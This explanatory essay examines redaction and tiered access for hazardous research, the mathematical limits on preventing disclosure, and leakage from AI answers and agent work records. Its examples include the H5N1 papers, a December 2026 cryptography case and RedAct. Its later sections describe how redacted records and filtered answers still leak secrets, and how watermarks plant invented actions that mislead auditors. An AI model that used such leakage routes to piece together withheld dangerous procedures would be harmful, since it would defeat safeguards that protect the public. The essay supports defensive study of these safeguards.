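In 2011, two research teams found they could make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed nearly 60% of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

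The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never recommended this kind of redaction before. The journals were willing to consider redacting the papers if the government found a way to give the full versions to the researchers and health officials who needed them.

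Health laboratories in countries with bird flu outbreaks had a good reason to ask for the omitted details, because they wanted to know which genetic changes to look for in samples from poultry and patients. Many of these laboratories were outside the United States, and their governments had been sharing virus samples on the understanding that they would benefit from the research.

The US government could not find a workable way to share the omitted details only with qualified flu researchers. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified worldwide, then trust all of them to keep the secret. American export rules exempted research that scientists intended to publish openly, but might not have exempted a paper sent only to selected foreigners. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. In February 2012, experts at a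 World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing redacted versions quickly.

The redaction would also have come late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the board gave its advice, and journalists had reported on the talk.

The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 votes to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The revised papers explained the risks more clearly. Fouchier's made clear, for instance, that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. The board also gave weight to the benefits for disease surveillance. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

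Some members thought the board had given in. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that officials had chosen the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. He thought they had been more interested in getting out of an awkward situation than in weighing the risks. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, also dissented and later published his reasons.

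The dissenters had a point, because the lack of a secure way to share the details made redaction impractical but didn't make full publication safe. If the board had judged the methods too dangerous even for a redacted paper with limited sharing, it could have advised against publishing anything. Even that would not have hidden the most important fact, that two teams had succeeded, because flu researchers around the world already knew it.

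### The botulinum sequence

Scientists withheld a detail more successfully the following year. Stephen Arnon and Jason Barash, of California's public health department, reported in October 2013 that bacteria from a baby with botulism made what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. Arnon's team consulted several US government agencies and published its findings in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* without the toxin's genetic sequence, which scientists normally put in a public database. The team planned to release the sequence once a treatment was available.

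By 2015, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere had found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and that an antitoxin hospitals already had could neutralise it. This removed the reason for secrecy, and the sequence became public.

This is one of the few cases in which redaction worked. The team withheld a single, well-defined item, and readers could not infer it from the rest of the paper. Like a patient's record number, a genetic sequence is long and fairly arbitrary, so it is harder to guess than an oven temperature. The team had also said in advance under what conditions it would release the sequence.

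However, the secrecy made it harder to check the claim used to justify it. Other laboratories needed the sequence or the bacteria to find out whether the toxin resisted treatment, and most had neither. If they had been able to study the toxin from the start, they might have discovered sooner that the secrecy was unnecessary.

### Giving the details to vetted readers

In October 2025, *Science* tried something like the system that the US government had failed to set up for the bird flu papers. Researchers at Microsoft had studied the software that DNA manufacturers use to check customers' orders for dangerous sequences. They found that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins in ways that some of this software didn't recognise. They never made any of the proteins, so they could not be certain which ones would work.

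Before publishing, the researchers told the software's developers and government officials about the problem and spent months helping to fix it. The updated software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work, so the fix was still incomplete when the paper came out.

The published paper describes the problem and the results, but leaves out the most sensitive data and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds this material in tiers according to how dangerous it is. Anyone who wants access must say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement limiting how they use the material. The system also has rules for making material public when it is no longer sensitive. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run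 it.

This *tiered access* solves the main practical problem of 2012, because someone now has the responsibility and funding to decide who qualifies. This case was also easier, because the people who most urgently needed the data were a fairly small number of companies and software developers, and Microsoft had worked with many of them before publication. The flu researchers of 2012 were scattered across government and university laboratories worldwide.

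Vetting doesn't limit what the open paper reveals. Every reader learns that the software had a weakness and what kind of tool exposed it. The researchers reduced this danger by getting the software fixed before publishing, so an attacker who read the paper would learn mostly about an old problem.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The newest case concerns the mathematics of encryption, which protects messages and payments by relying on problems that are too hard to solve in practice. A future quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements known as post-quantum standards.

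AI companies have published some attacks on encryption in full. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that an AI model helped to find, neither of which affected any system in use. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic also released research on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. It had shared those findings privately earlier that month (Knodel, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, 2026).

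Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) revealed that AI companies had also told the government about discoveries they had not published. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the agency's wording and the first reactions to it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports what British officials added. Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026).

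| Date | Who spoke | What they made public |
|---|---|---|
| December 2 | NSA | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use |
| December 2 | NSA and two other US government bodies | There was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery was new and valid, and separate from the research that Anthropic had published that week |
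| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models; the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, and the post-quantum standards did not share them |

The two companies named no algorithms. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Even a date can help a rival estimate how long a discovery took, and therefore whether it is worth trying to repeat.

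Nearly everything in the table was meant to calm people or clear up confusion, but it also helped readers rule out possibilities. For example, it was unclear at first whether the NSA was referring to the research Anthropic had just published. Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, settled the question by telling journalists that the two were "not in the same ballpark". He declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

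The same thing would happen with a harmless secret. Suppose the National Trust announced that one of its 200 recipes contained a serious misprint but wouldn't say which. Worried bakers ask about the cakes, and the charity truthfully replies that all 110 cake recipes are fine. People with nut allergies then ask about the 60 other recipes that contain nuts, and get the same answer. The charity has never named the faulty recipe, but its answers have narrowed the possibilities to 30. If it refused to answer the next question, people would probably infer something from that too.

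*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how security experts studied the official wording for clues. Some posted guesses about particular algorithms, which Soghoian warns may or may not be accurate. Readers also looked for meaning in what officials had left out. NIST said on December 3 that it was still confident in its post-quantum standards, but Soghoian points out that this seemed to refer only to Anthropic's published research, not to the private disclosures.

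Saying little also caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, writes that the lack of detail left an "information vacuum", which people online filled with fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Bitcoin's price plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official reassuring people that they "don't need to hoard food". Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline.

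The source of the discoveries was also hard to keep quiet. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the *Financial Times* reported on December 3 that the companies' unreleased models had found the weaknesses. The companies confirmed this two days later.

Still, the case for withholding the method is stronger here than it was for bird flu, because most defenders don't need it. A bank can switch to the post-quantum standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with its old encryption, but a health laboratory can't look for a genetic change that nobody has described to it. Knodel argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Soghoian thinks the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the NSA, but doesn't call for the methods to be published.

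The US government may go further and restrict the research itself. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial AI users can do. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the agency has already halted the companies' research in this area and wants a "first look" at future findings. The companies object that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

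Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States also do such research. They have not said whether they found the same flaws, but a secret that two teams can reach independently is unlikely to last forever. The hydrogen bomb case also ended because of independent work, which Charles Hansen described in a letter.

The secret therefore only has to last until people replace the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, although Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic. Switching can't protect messages that someone has already copied, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later.

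## Mathematical limits on preventing disclosure

Readers with outside knowledge have identified people in redacted insurance records, search histories and film ratings. The publishers could have been more careful in all three cases, but computer scientists have proved that no amount of care can rule out such failures unless the release is useless.

### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a goal for organisations that publish statistics. As Cynthia Dwork put it in *Differential Privacy* (2006), nobody with access to the statistics should be able to learn anything about a person that they couldn't learn without that access.

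Dwork uses an example about height to show why this fails. Suppose people's exact heights are private, and a statistics office publishes the average height of women of each nationality. A reader has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the published average is 66 inches, the reader can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall. The reader could have learned fairly little from the rumour alone and nothing specific to Gross from the average alone.

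The office may never have measured Gross. It has no record of hers to redact, and it still gave away her height.

The outside knowledge can be ordinary. In an example from *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015), an official lets slip that a man gave a charity twice the average donation. If the charity later reports that 200 donors gave $10,000 in total, anyone who heard the official can work out that the man gave $100.

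### Why no useful release can meet the goal

A statistics office could protect Terry Gross's height by withholding the average height of Lithuanian women, but another reader might know how her height compares with the Latvian average. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that for any useful release of statistics, there is some piece of outside knowledge that would let a reader learn private information from it. They published a fuller version of the proof in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010).

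For example, a town's health office might be about to announce whether most residents have had a flu vaccine. Anna, a resident, wants to keep private whether she has diabetes. Someone who has seen all the records tells a reader, "Either Anna has diabetes and most of the town is vaccinated, or neither is true." The reader learns nothing about Anna from this hint alone, because both vaccination results seem equally likely. Once the office announces the result, the reader knows whether she has diabetes.

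The hint works like a coded message, and the published statistic is the key. The proof constructs a hint of this kind for any useful release:

1. Take the facts that readers will learn from the release and could not have predicted.
2. Convert those facts, by a fixed rule, into a string of random-looking digits as long as the secret.
3. Use the digits to scramble the secret, and give the reader the scrambled version along with the rule.
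4. A reader who also has the release can recompute the digits and unscramble the secret. To anyone else, the hint looks like noise.

Rounding the published figures or adding some noise to them doesn't prevent this, because the person who makes the hint can choose a rule that produces the same digits from slightly different figures.

The proof requires the release to be unpredictable enough to hide the secret. For a secret with 1,024 possible values, a reader's best guess at everything in the release must have less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. A detailed statistical table could easily be that unpredictable. The vaccine example works with a single yes-or-no answer only because that answer was a fair coin toss and had nothing to do with Anna.

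The full data must also contain a secret that is hard to guess from the release alone. Suppose 99% of possible databases contain such a secret, and a reader with only the release could guess it 5% of the time. A reader with both the hint and the release would succeed at least 99% of the time, but one with only the hint would succeed barely more than 5% of the time.

The proof's least realistic assumption is that someone with access to the data supplies a tailor-made hint. Dwork and Naor accept that their attacker is "arguably contrived", and they don't think publishers should give up on limiting disclosure. Their proof shows that a publisher can't guarantee Dalenius's goal against every reader, but it doesn't show how many real readers have damaging outside knowledge.

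A publisher can always prevent disclosure by releasing nothing or only random noise. Dwork and Naor write that the difficulty comes from requiring the release to be useful.

Encryption can meet a very similar standard because the intended recipient of a coded message has a key and an eavesdropper doesn't. Honest readers of a public release have no such advantage over an attacker, since both get the same text. The same problem arises when an AI company's chatbot answers an anonymous user. Vetting readers, as IBBIS does for Microsoft's toxin data, partly restores the advantage by giving approved readers text that others can't see.

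### What differential privacy promises

Dwork responded to the impossibility result by proposing a different goal. A publisher can't promise Anna that nobody will learn anything about her, but it can promise that including her record will make very little difference to what anybody learns. This is differential privacy, the guarantee that Xin and colleagues tried on patient descriptions. Dwork developed it with Frank McSherry. A method of producing a release satisfies it if

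Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

Here K is the method, which must involve randomness. D₁ and D₂ are any two datasets that differ by one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection.

If ε is 0.1, exp(0.1) is about 1.105, so including Anna's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record is in the data, and that the other records don't indicate whether it is. The release can raise that chance to 52.5% at most.

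The randomness usually comes from added noise, and the amount of noise depends on how much one person's record can change the result. If a hospital publishes its number of flu patients, adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most one. With ε at 0.1, the hospital needs noise that shifts the published count by about ten on average. That hardly matters in a count of 12,000, but it makes a count of 12 nearly useless. This also helps explain Xin and colleagues' poor results, since a description of one patient consists of the details that the noise is meant to hide.

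The office can add noise to its average and fully keep its privacy promise, but a reader who has heard the rumour will still learn Terry Gross's height almost exactly. The promise applies only to harm that comes from including a person's own record. In Dwork's example, an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to insure Gross, and her chance of being insured is nearly the same whether or not the database includes her record.

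### Why it doesn't help with a hazardous method

A hazardous method is a fact about the world, so it doesn't belong to any one record. Suppose someone compiles 1,000 sponge recipes, most of which bake at about 180°C, and publishes the average temperature with differential privacy. Removing one recipe hardly changes the average, so the publisher needs to add very little noise, and readers learn the right temperature. Differential privacy is meant to allow this, just as it lets medical researchers learn that a drug causes headaches without learning which patients had them.

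Protecting a group of records together is possible in principle, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. For a group of *c* records, the limit rises from exp(ε) to exp(ε*c*). With ε at 0.1 and 1,000 recipes, the limit is exp(100), a 44-digit number that is too large to provide any meaningful protection.

Differential privacy could help if a hazardous detail appeared in only one document, because an AI company could use it to train a model that was nearly independent of that document. If the company knew which document contained the detail, it could instead leave that document out of the training data. Neither approach would stop the model from inferring the detail from general chemistry or biology.

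### What a guarantee has to assume about the reader

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) argues that no method can provide both privacy and usefulness without assumptions about how the data were generated. That includes differential privacy, which people sometimes describe as a guarantee that holds whatever the data look like and whatever the reader knows.

Their reasoning resembles Dwork and Naor's. Suppose a town publishes its number of flu cases with noise of about ten, and a reader has good reason to believe that either the town had about 100 cases and Anna stayed well, or it had about 1,000 and she caught flu. If the published figure is 993, this reader can conclude that Anna was ill. For any release accurate enough to distinguish two possible sets of data, there could be a reader whose knowledge links the difference to somebody's secret.

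Milder versions of such a reader are common because people's records affect one another. In an example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, Bob joins a social network and introduces his friends to each other. Deleting Bob's record afterwards doesn't delete the friendships he caused, so the network still contains evidence of him. Flu also links the records of people who live together. If ten people in a house always catch it together, a reader who is unsure whether they had it is comparing data that differ in ten records. With ε at 0.1, the reader's confidence that they had it could rise from 50% to 73%, compared with 52.5% for a single independent record.

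Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the publisher promised. A defender of differential privacy can reply that the publisher promised Bob only that his own record would make little difference to the output, and kept that promise. Kifer and Machanavajjhala think people care whether anyone can detect that they took part, and Bob's participation also changed other people's records. To hide his participation, the publisher has to make assumptions about how far his influence spread and what readers know about it.

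### Measuring how much an AI answer gives away

Differential privacy compares data with and without one record, whereas leakage compares a reader's beliefs before and after reading. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to measure leakage from AI answers. They start with a question whose correct answer a provider wants to keep from the reader, and define the leakage as

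leakage = final belief × ln(final belief ÷ initial belief)

where each belief is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The logarithm alone would be a poor guide to danger because it gives every ninefold rise in a reader's belief the same value, ln 9, or about 2.20. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would score the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, which leaves the reader almost certain to get the answer wrong. Multiplying by the final belief separates the two cases, giving a leakage of 0.9 × 2.20, or about 1.98, for the first and 0.009 × 2.20, or about 0.02, for the second.

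| Belief before reading | Belief after reading | Logarithm alone | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.61 | 0.46 |

The 0.4 to 0.85 row describes the baker who became more confident that a sponge bakes at 180°C. A reader who starts at 0.5 gains less than one who starts at 0.1 and reaches the same final belief, which makes sense because the better-informed reader needed less help. A misleading answer produces a negative score, so under this measure, as under the one Duong and colleagues used, an answer that confuses the reader can be counted as safe.

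The last row shows a more serious weakness. Narrowing 1,000 equally likely answers to ten scores only 0.46, less than a quarter of the score for going from 0.1 to 0.9. But for details that people can check by experiment, such as an oven temperature, a provider would have to count a shortlist as a serious leak.

Glukhov and colleagues also applied the measure to AI answers that had passed safety filters and found that the answers still leaked some of the information the filters were meant to protect.

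### What a limit on leakage costs

An AI company may want to guarantee that the average leakage from an answer stays below some limit for every forbidden question and every reader it is worried about. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple way to do this: the model gives its real answer only some of the time and otherwise returns a blank. If the worst possible question would leak 2 units on average and the limit is 0.1, the model can answer one time in 20. Its usefulness also falls to a twentieth wherever the company applies the rule. A limit covering everything one user asks would be stricter still, because leakage can add up across answers.

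The calculation assumes that a blank reveals nothing and has no value to an honest user. Random blanks reveal nothing, but a real refusal depends on the question and may confirm that the user has asked about something important. A real refusal can also help an honest user, for instance by pointing a student to a textbook. Since no company would withhold answers at random, the calculation is best read as an illustration of how much usefulness a guarantee can sacrifice.

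Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method, including careful redaction. They measure usefulness by how much an honest user learns about their own question. What the user learns either bears on the forbidden question or goes beyond it, and the company caps how much an answer can reveal about forbidden conclusions. An honest user can therefore learn a lot only if the answer is mainly about something else or points toward a harmless conclusion.

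In the cake recipe, the forbidden fact is the oven temperature. Hiding it doesn't affect someone who asks how to make buttercream, because they don't need it. Someone who wants a cake could get a no-bake recipe instead. But someone who asks why their sponge keeps burning needs to know the temperature, and no redaction can help them while hiding it from everyone else.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". The theorem supports this where honest and forbidden questions overlap, but elsewhere its limit may be too loose to reduce utility for anyone. The overlap is large in dual-use subjects such as virology, and probably tiny in most of what people ask a chatbot.

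To apply the theorem, a company also has to list the forbidden questions and answers, and specify what the readers it wants to guard against already believe. It then has to find the worst combination of reader and question, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge becomes harder as the number of questions grows. If the list omits a well-informed reader, the guarantee doesn't cover that person. Kifer and Machanavajjhala described the same problem, and it is harder for AI answers because a census office at least knows what its data contain.

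### How much leaks in practice

These theorems rule out perfect protection, but they don't establish how much information leaks, which could be anywhere from negligible to almost total. In the hospital study by Jiang and colleagues, for example, redacted notes did leak information, but the best attack found the right patient only 0.34% of the time.

Dalenius himself came to treat disclosure as a matter of degree. According to *Data Swapping Variations on a Theme by Dalenius and Reiss*, most approaches to protecting published data in the 1970s had almost no formal statistics behind them. Dalenius and his colleague Reiss then built on Dalenius's 1977 paper and defined the limits on disclosure in terms of probability. A publisher who accepts that definition has to measure the leakage and decide how much to tolerate.

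Redaction can reduce leakage with only a modest loss of usefulness. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) tested a system in which AI models edited answers to remove sensitive content whose harm depends on context. Across 13 models, the average usefulness score fell by about 10%, from 6.04 to 5.45, while the leakage rate fell from 78% to 51%, so about half of the answers still leaked. Two standard safety filters detected almost none of this kind of content.

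Current models may also leak far more than the mathematics requires. *SNEAK* (2026) tests whether a model can write a useful message about a secret without giving the secret away. Several models wrote messages that were almost as useful as possible but leaked heavily. Vaguer messages leaked less but were less useful. People who did the same task wrote highly useful messages that leaked much less. At least some of the models' leakage on this task therefore came from a lack of skill, which better models could overcome.

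## Records of AI agents' work: removing the procedure and keeping the record

The closest published test of removing a method from AI output uses records of AI agents' work. An agent may take hundreds of steps on a long job, such as analysing a set of data files, and its software can save every step. Companies have good reasons to publish these records, but the records may reveal expert methods that the companies would rather keep private.

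### What a work record contains

A record starts with the agent's instructions and tools and ends with its final answer and grade. In between, the model repeatedly reasons in writing, uses a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and decides what to do next. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can trust an agent's test score without examining these records. When they read the records from a customer-service test, they found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Leaving those tasks out raised the average share of tasks that agents got right in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

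Outsiders can also find such faults if the records are public. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) released the complete records of 21,730 agent runs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) used them to explain why a general-purpose agent had scored 13 points below a specialised one on airline customer service. The grading software had checked only about half of the general-purpose agent's attempts and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the unchecked attempts by the same rule, the two agents tied.

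The secret a company might want to keep is usually a *skill*. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent can load when needed. A bank might write one explaining how its analysts value a company. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that good skills let agents solve many tasks they otherwise couldn't.

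The bank can keep the folder private, but a record of an agent following the instructions reveals much of their content. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) reports that agents using skills reconstructed from such records succeeded 6.88 percentage points more often, on average, than agents with no skill. Kirgis and colleagues expect companies to cite trade secrets as a reason not to publish, and recommend combining redaction with restricted access.

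### How RedAct rewrites a record

Xu and colleagues designed their program, RedAct, for a skill's owner, who knows what the secret is. A language model reads the task and the skill and lists the items to protect, such as formulas, thresholds, tool choices and ways of checking the result. A person merges any duplicates. Another model then rewrites the agent's messages in vaguer terms but keeps the order of the steps, the evidence of which tools the agent used, and the final answer.

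In one example, an agent has to find out whether a lake is warming and why. The original record includes the statistical methods and software the agent used. The redacted record reduces this to the agent writing a script and running "the analysis", but keeps the findings that the lake warmed by about 0.088°C a year and that heat-related factors such as air temperature accounted for about 53% of the trend.

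One of the methods is still recognisable because the agent's script had printed a table headed "Loadings Matrix". A statistician would know from this heading that the agent used factor analysis, a way of grouping related variables. RedAct rewrites the agent's own messages but only shortens the replies from its tools, so the heading stayed in the record. The redaction missed it, much like the "gas mark 4" in the cake recipe.

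### What other agents gained from the records

Xu and colleagues tested RedAct on 75 tasks that involved 154 skills across seven fields, including chemistry, finance and the life sciences. An agent with the right skills first completed each task and left a record. Other agents then attempted the same task with the records but without the skills. The test used six AI models, with five attempts per task.

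The agents could learn from the records in three ways. A single model could turn them into a new skill, several agents could write and refine a skill together, or an agent could look up similar records as it worked. The table shows the average share of automatic checks the agents passed, so partly finished tasks get some credit.

| What the agent had | All 75 tasks | The 17 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
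| No skill and no records | 68.0% | 51.3% |
| The original skill | 76.5% | 63.5% |
| A skill that one model wrote from original records | 73.5% | 57.8% |
| A skill that one model wrote from redacted records | 67.5% | 56.1% |
| A skill that several agents wrote from original records | 73.7% | 61.8% |
| A skill that several agents wrote from redacted records | 66.3% | 49.9% |
| Original records to look up | 71.8% | 58.1% |
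| Redacted records to look up | 65.5% | 49.4% |

*Skill transfer* is the share of the original skill's benefit that an agent gets from the records. The original skill raised the average from 68.0% to 76.5%, a gain of 8.5 points. A skill that one model wrote from the original records raised the average by 5.5 points, so the transfer was 5.5/8.5, or about 65%. Across the three methods, skill transfer from the original records ranged from 44.7% to 67.1%.

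With redacted records, skill transfer fell below zero for all three methods, so on average the agents did slightly worse than agents with no records. A negative score is no better for the owner than zero, since a real reader can ignore a record that doesn't help. The vague wording may have confused the agents, as swapped pronouns confused the model in Duong and colleagues' experiment until they told it about the swap.

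### Why the benefit vanished with 29% of the items still there

RedAct removed 70.6% of the protected items. That recall would be too low for clinical notes, where one missed name can identify a patient. But the parts of a procedure depend on one another, so a reader who finds only three of the ten settings a method needs still can't use it without working out the other seven.

Some of the leftover items were probably harmless too. The list of protected items could include column names and file formats, which RedAct has to keep if the final answer uses them. Others may have remained because the published algorithm doesn't reject a rewrite that leaves a protected item in, although it does reject one that loses the final answer.

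This result is less reassuring to an owner of hazardous information, because an expert who already knows seven of the ten settings needs only the other three, and the redactor might have missed those three.

### Rewriting without a list

Xu and colleagues also asked a model to rewrite the records without giving it a list of what to protect. They ran this comparison only with Claude Opus 4.6.

| How Opus 4.6 used the records | Skill transfer, original records | Skill transfer, rewritten without a list | Skill transfer, rewritten with a list |
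|---|---|---|---|
| A skill that one model wrote | 77% | 52% | −37% |
| A skill that several agents wrote | 32% | 23% | −17% |
| Records to look up | 28% | 2% | −24% |

Without the list, rewriting left about two thirds of the benefit when the agents turned the records into a skill. Rewriting seemed to work much better when Opus looked the records up instead, but that depends on the measure. Opus completed 57.9% of tasks with the rewritten records, compared with 49.8% with no records.

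A model can easily make a text vaguer without removing the parts that matter, and the list identifies those parts. The owner of a skill can write such a list because everything secret about the skill is in one folder. An AI company would need a list for every dangerous subject, and each list would be dangerous itself.

### The hard tasks

Redaction had a weakness, not visible in the averages, on the 17 hardest tasks, where an agent has the most to gain from somebody else's expertise. A skill that one model wrote from original records raised the share of checks passed on these tasks by 6.5 points. A skill written from redacted records still raised it by 4.8 points, so redaction removed only about a quarter of the benefit. The other two ways of using redacted records gave no benefit on these tasks.

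Five of the six models still gained from the redacted records on hard tasks, and three of them gained more than they had from the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 48.9% of the checks with no records, 58.3% with a skill from the original records and 57.8% with one from the redacted records. RedAct worked best on Opus 4.6, which was the only model that lost the whole benefit and the one used to compare rewriting with and without a list.

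Most of the remaining benefit was partial progress. On average, the agents completed 33.2% of the hard tasks with no records, 39.5% with a skill from the original records and 34.7% with one from the redacted records. With only 17 hard tasks, differences this small could be partly due to chance, but they are still a reason not to assume that redaction with a good average score protects the most valuable procedures.

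### Whether the redacted record is still useful

The redacted records kept between 91.0% and 96.6% of several kinds of evidence that an auditor might need, including final answers and the names of tools. Two people rated 50 of the records for usefulness in an audit, and the average was 6.48 out of 10. On their scale, a 5 or 6 means a reader can tell roughly what the agent did but can't locate particular errors, and a 7 or 8 means the main workflow is clear but some details are missing. The records RedAct produces are therefore more useful for seeing what the agent did than for finding where it went wrong.

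An auditor also can't see what RedAct has changed. The rewriting model is instructed not to use markers such as "REDACTED" and to make the text read like an ordinary record. In some records, RedAct adds harmless actions that the agent never took, as a watermark. A model trained on those records may repeat the actions, which gives the owner evidence of copying. The two most reliable watermarks appeared in at least 93.6% of tests on models trained with them, and in at most 1.9% of tests on other models.

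Invented actions in a record can mislead people who use it as evidence. Liu found that 68% of 2,334 public records from the airline test contained actions by the grading software that looked like the agent's own. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the full correct sequence of actions. Marking every change in the record would prevent this confusion but would also show readers where the secrets had been.

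### More determined readers

The agents in the RedAct experiment learned from records using standard methods, which Xu and colleagues didn't adapt to the redaction. A competitor who knew about RedAct might do better. The skills also came from public collections, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. If so, the original skills would have helped less than real trade secrets, leaving less benefit for the redaction to remove.

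Having more records also helped. With one redacted record to look up, Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% of the checks. With eight, it passed 71.9%, almost the same as with none (72.1%), and it completed 52.5% of tasks compared with 49.8%. Redacted records remained less useful than the same number of originals, as Xu and colleagues emphasise, but they didn't test more than eight. An owner who publishes hundreds of redacted records can't assume they are as safe together as each is alone.

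Other evidence suggests that a defence can look stronger in an early test than it is. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing users a summary in place of a model's hidden reasoning did not reliably stop others from copying the model's abilities.

### Messages between agents

Some companies use teams of agents that send messages to one another, so a secret can leak before the agents produce a final answer. *AgentLeak* (2026) found that checking only the final outputs of such teams would miss 41.7% of privacy violations.

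Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, tested ways to redact these messages and the agents' shared memory, logs and other output. They adapted scenarios from *AgentLeak* in which agents handle private details in healthcare, finance, law and business, with rules about who may see each detail. In the 405 scenarios kept for the final test, the agents exposed 96.7% of the details that needed hiding when nothing was redacted. Blanket redaction, which deletes every private detail the software recognises, reduced this to 28.3%, but it let through only 20.5% of the details that the recipients were allowed to see.

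The paper's own method, RECONS, checks who will receive each detail before deciding whether to hide it. Its exposure rate was 29.25%, about the same as blanket redaction's, but it let through 94.1% of the permitted details. Only ten of the scenarios contained permitted details, so that advantage is hard to measure precisely.

Of the details that RECONS left exposed, 95.5% were ones that its detection software had never flagged. Ogundoyin and Ikram point out that blanket redaction has the same limit, since it can't delete what the software doesn't recognise. RECONS left exposed 17.6% of details such as names and addresses, 23.3% of those with a fixed format, such as account numbers, and 55.7% of those that depend on meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy. A hazardous procedure is probably closest to this last group, because people can describe it in many different words.

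The researchers also tested whether a model could infer a hidden detail from messages that didn't state it. They examined 179,098 cases, including pairs of messages and pairs of agents. The model judging the results reported 550 successes, but a manual check rejected every one. This is encouraging for arbitrary details like account numbers, but it is weaker evidence about procedures. The researchers could replace the secret in a scenario with a different one without changing anything else, so the surrounding text probably contained fewer clues than the rest of a procedure would.

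The experiment also did not cover secrets that influence a model's later answers without appearing in any message. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that a model's ordinary answers can carry traces of a secret it has been told to protect, even if it never states the secret. Software that searches the text for the secret would find nothing to redact.

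## AI answers that leave out dangerous detail

RedAct rewrites a record after an agent has finished its work. OpenAI tries to solve a similar problem earlier, by training its models to leave out dangerous details as they write. It introduced this method, called safe-completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025 and used it for both the chat and reasoning versions.

### From judging the request to judging the answer

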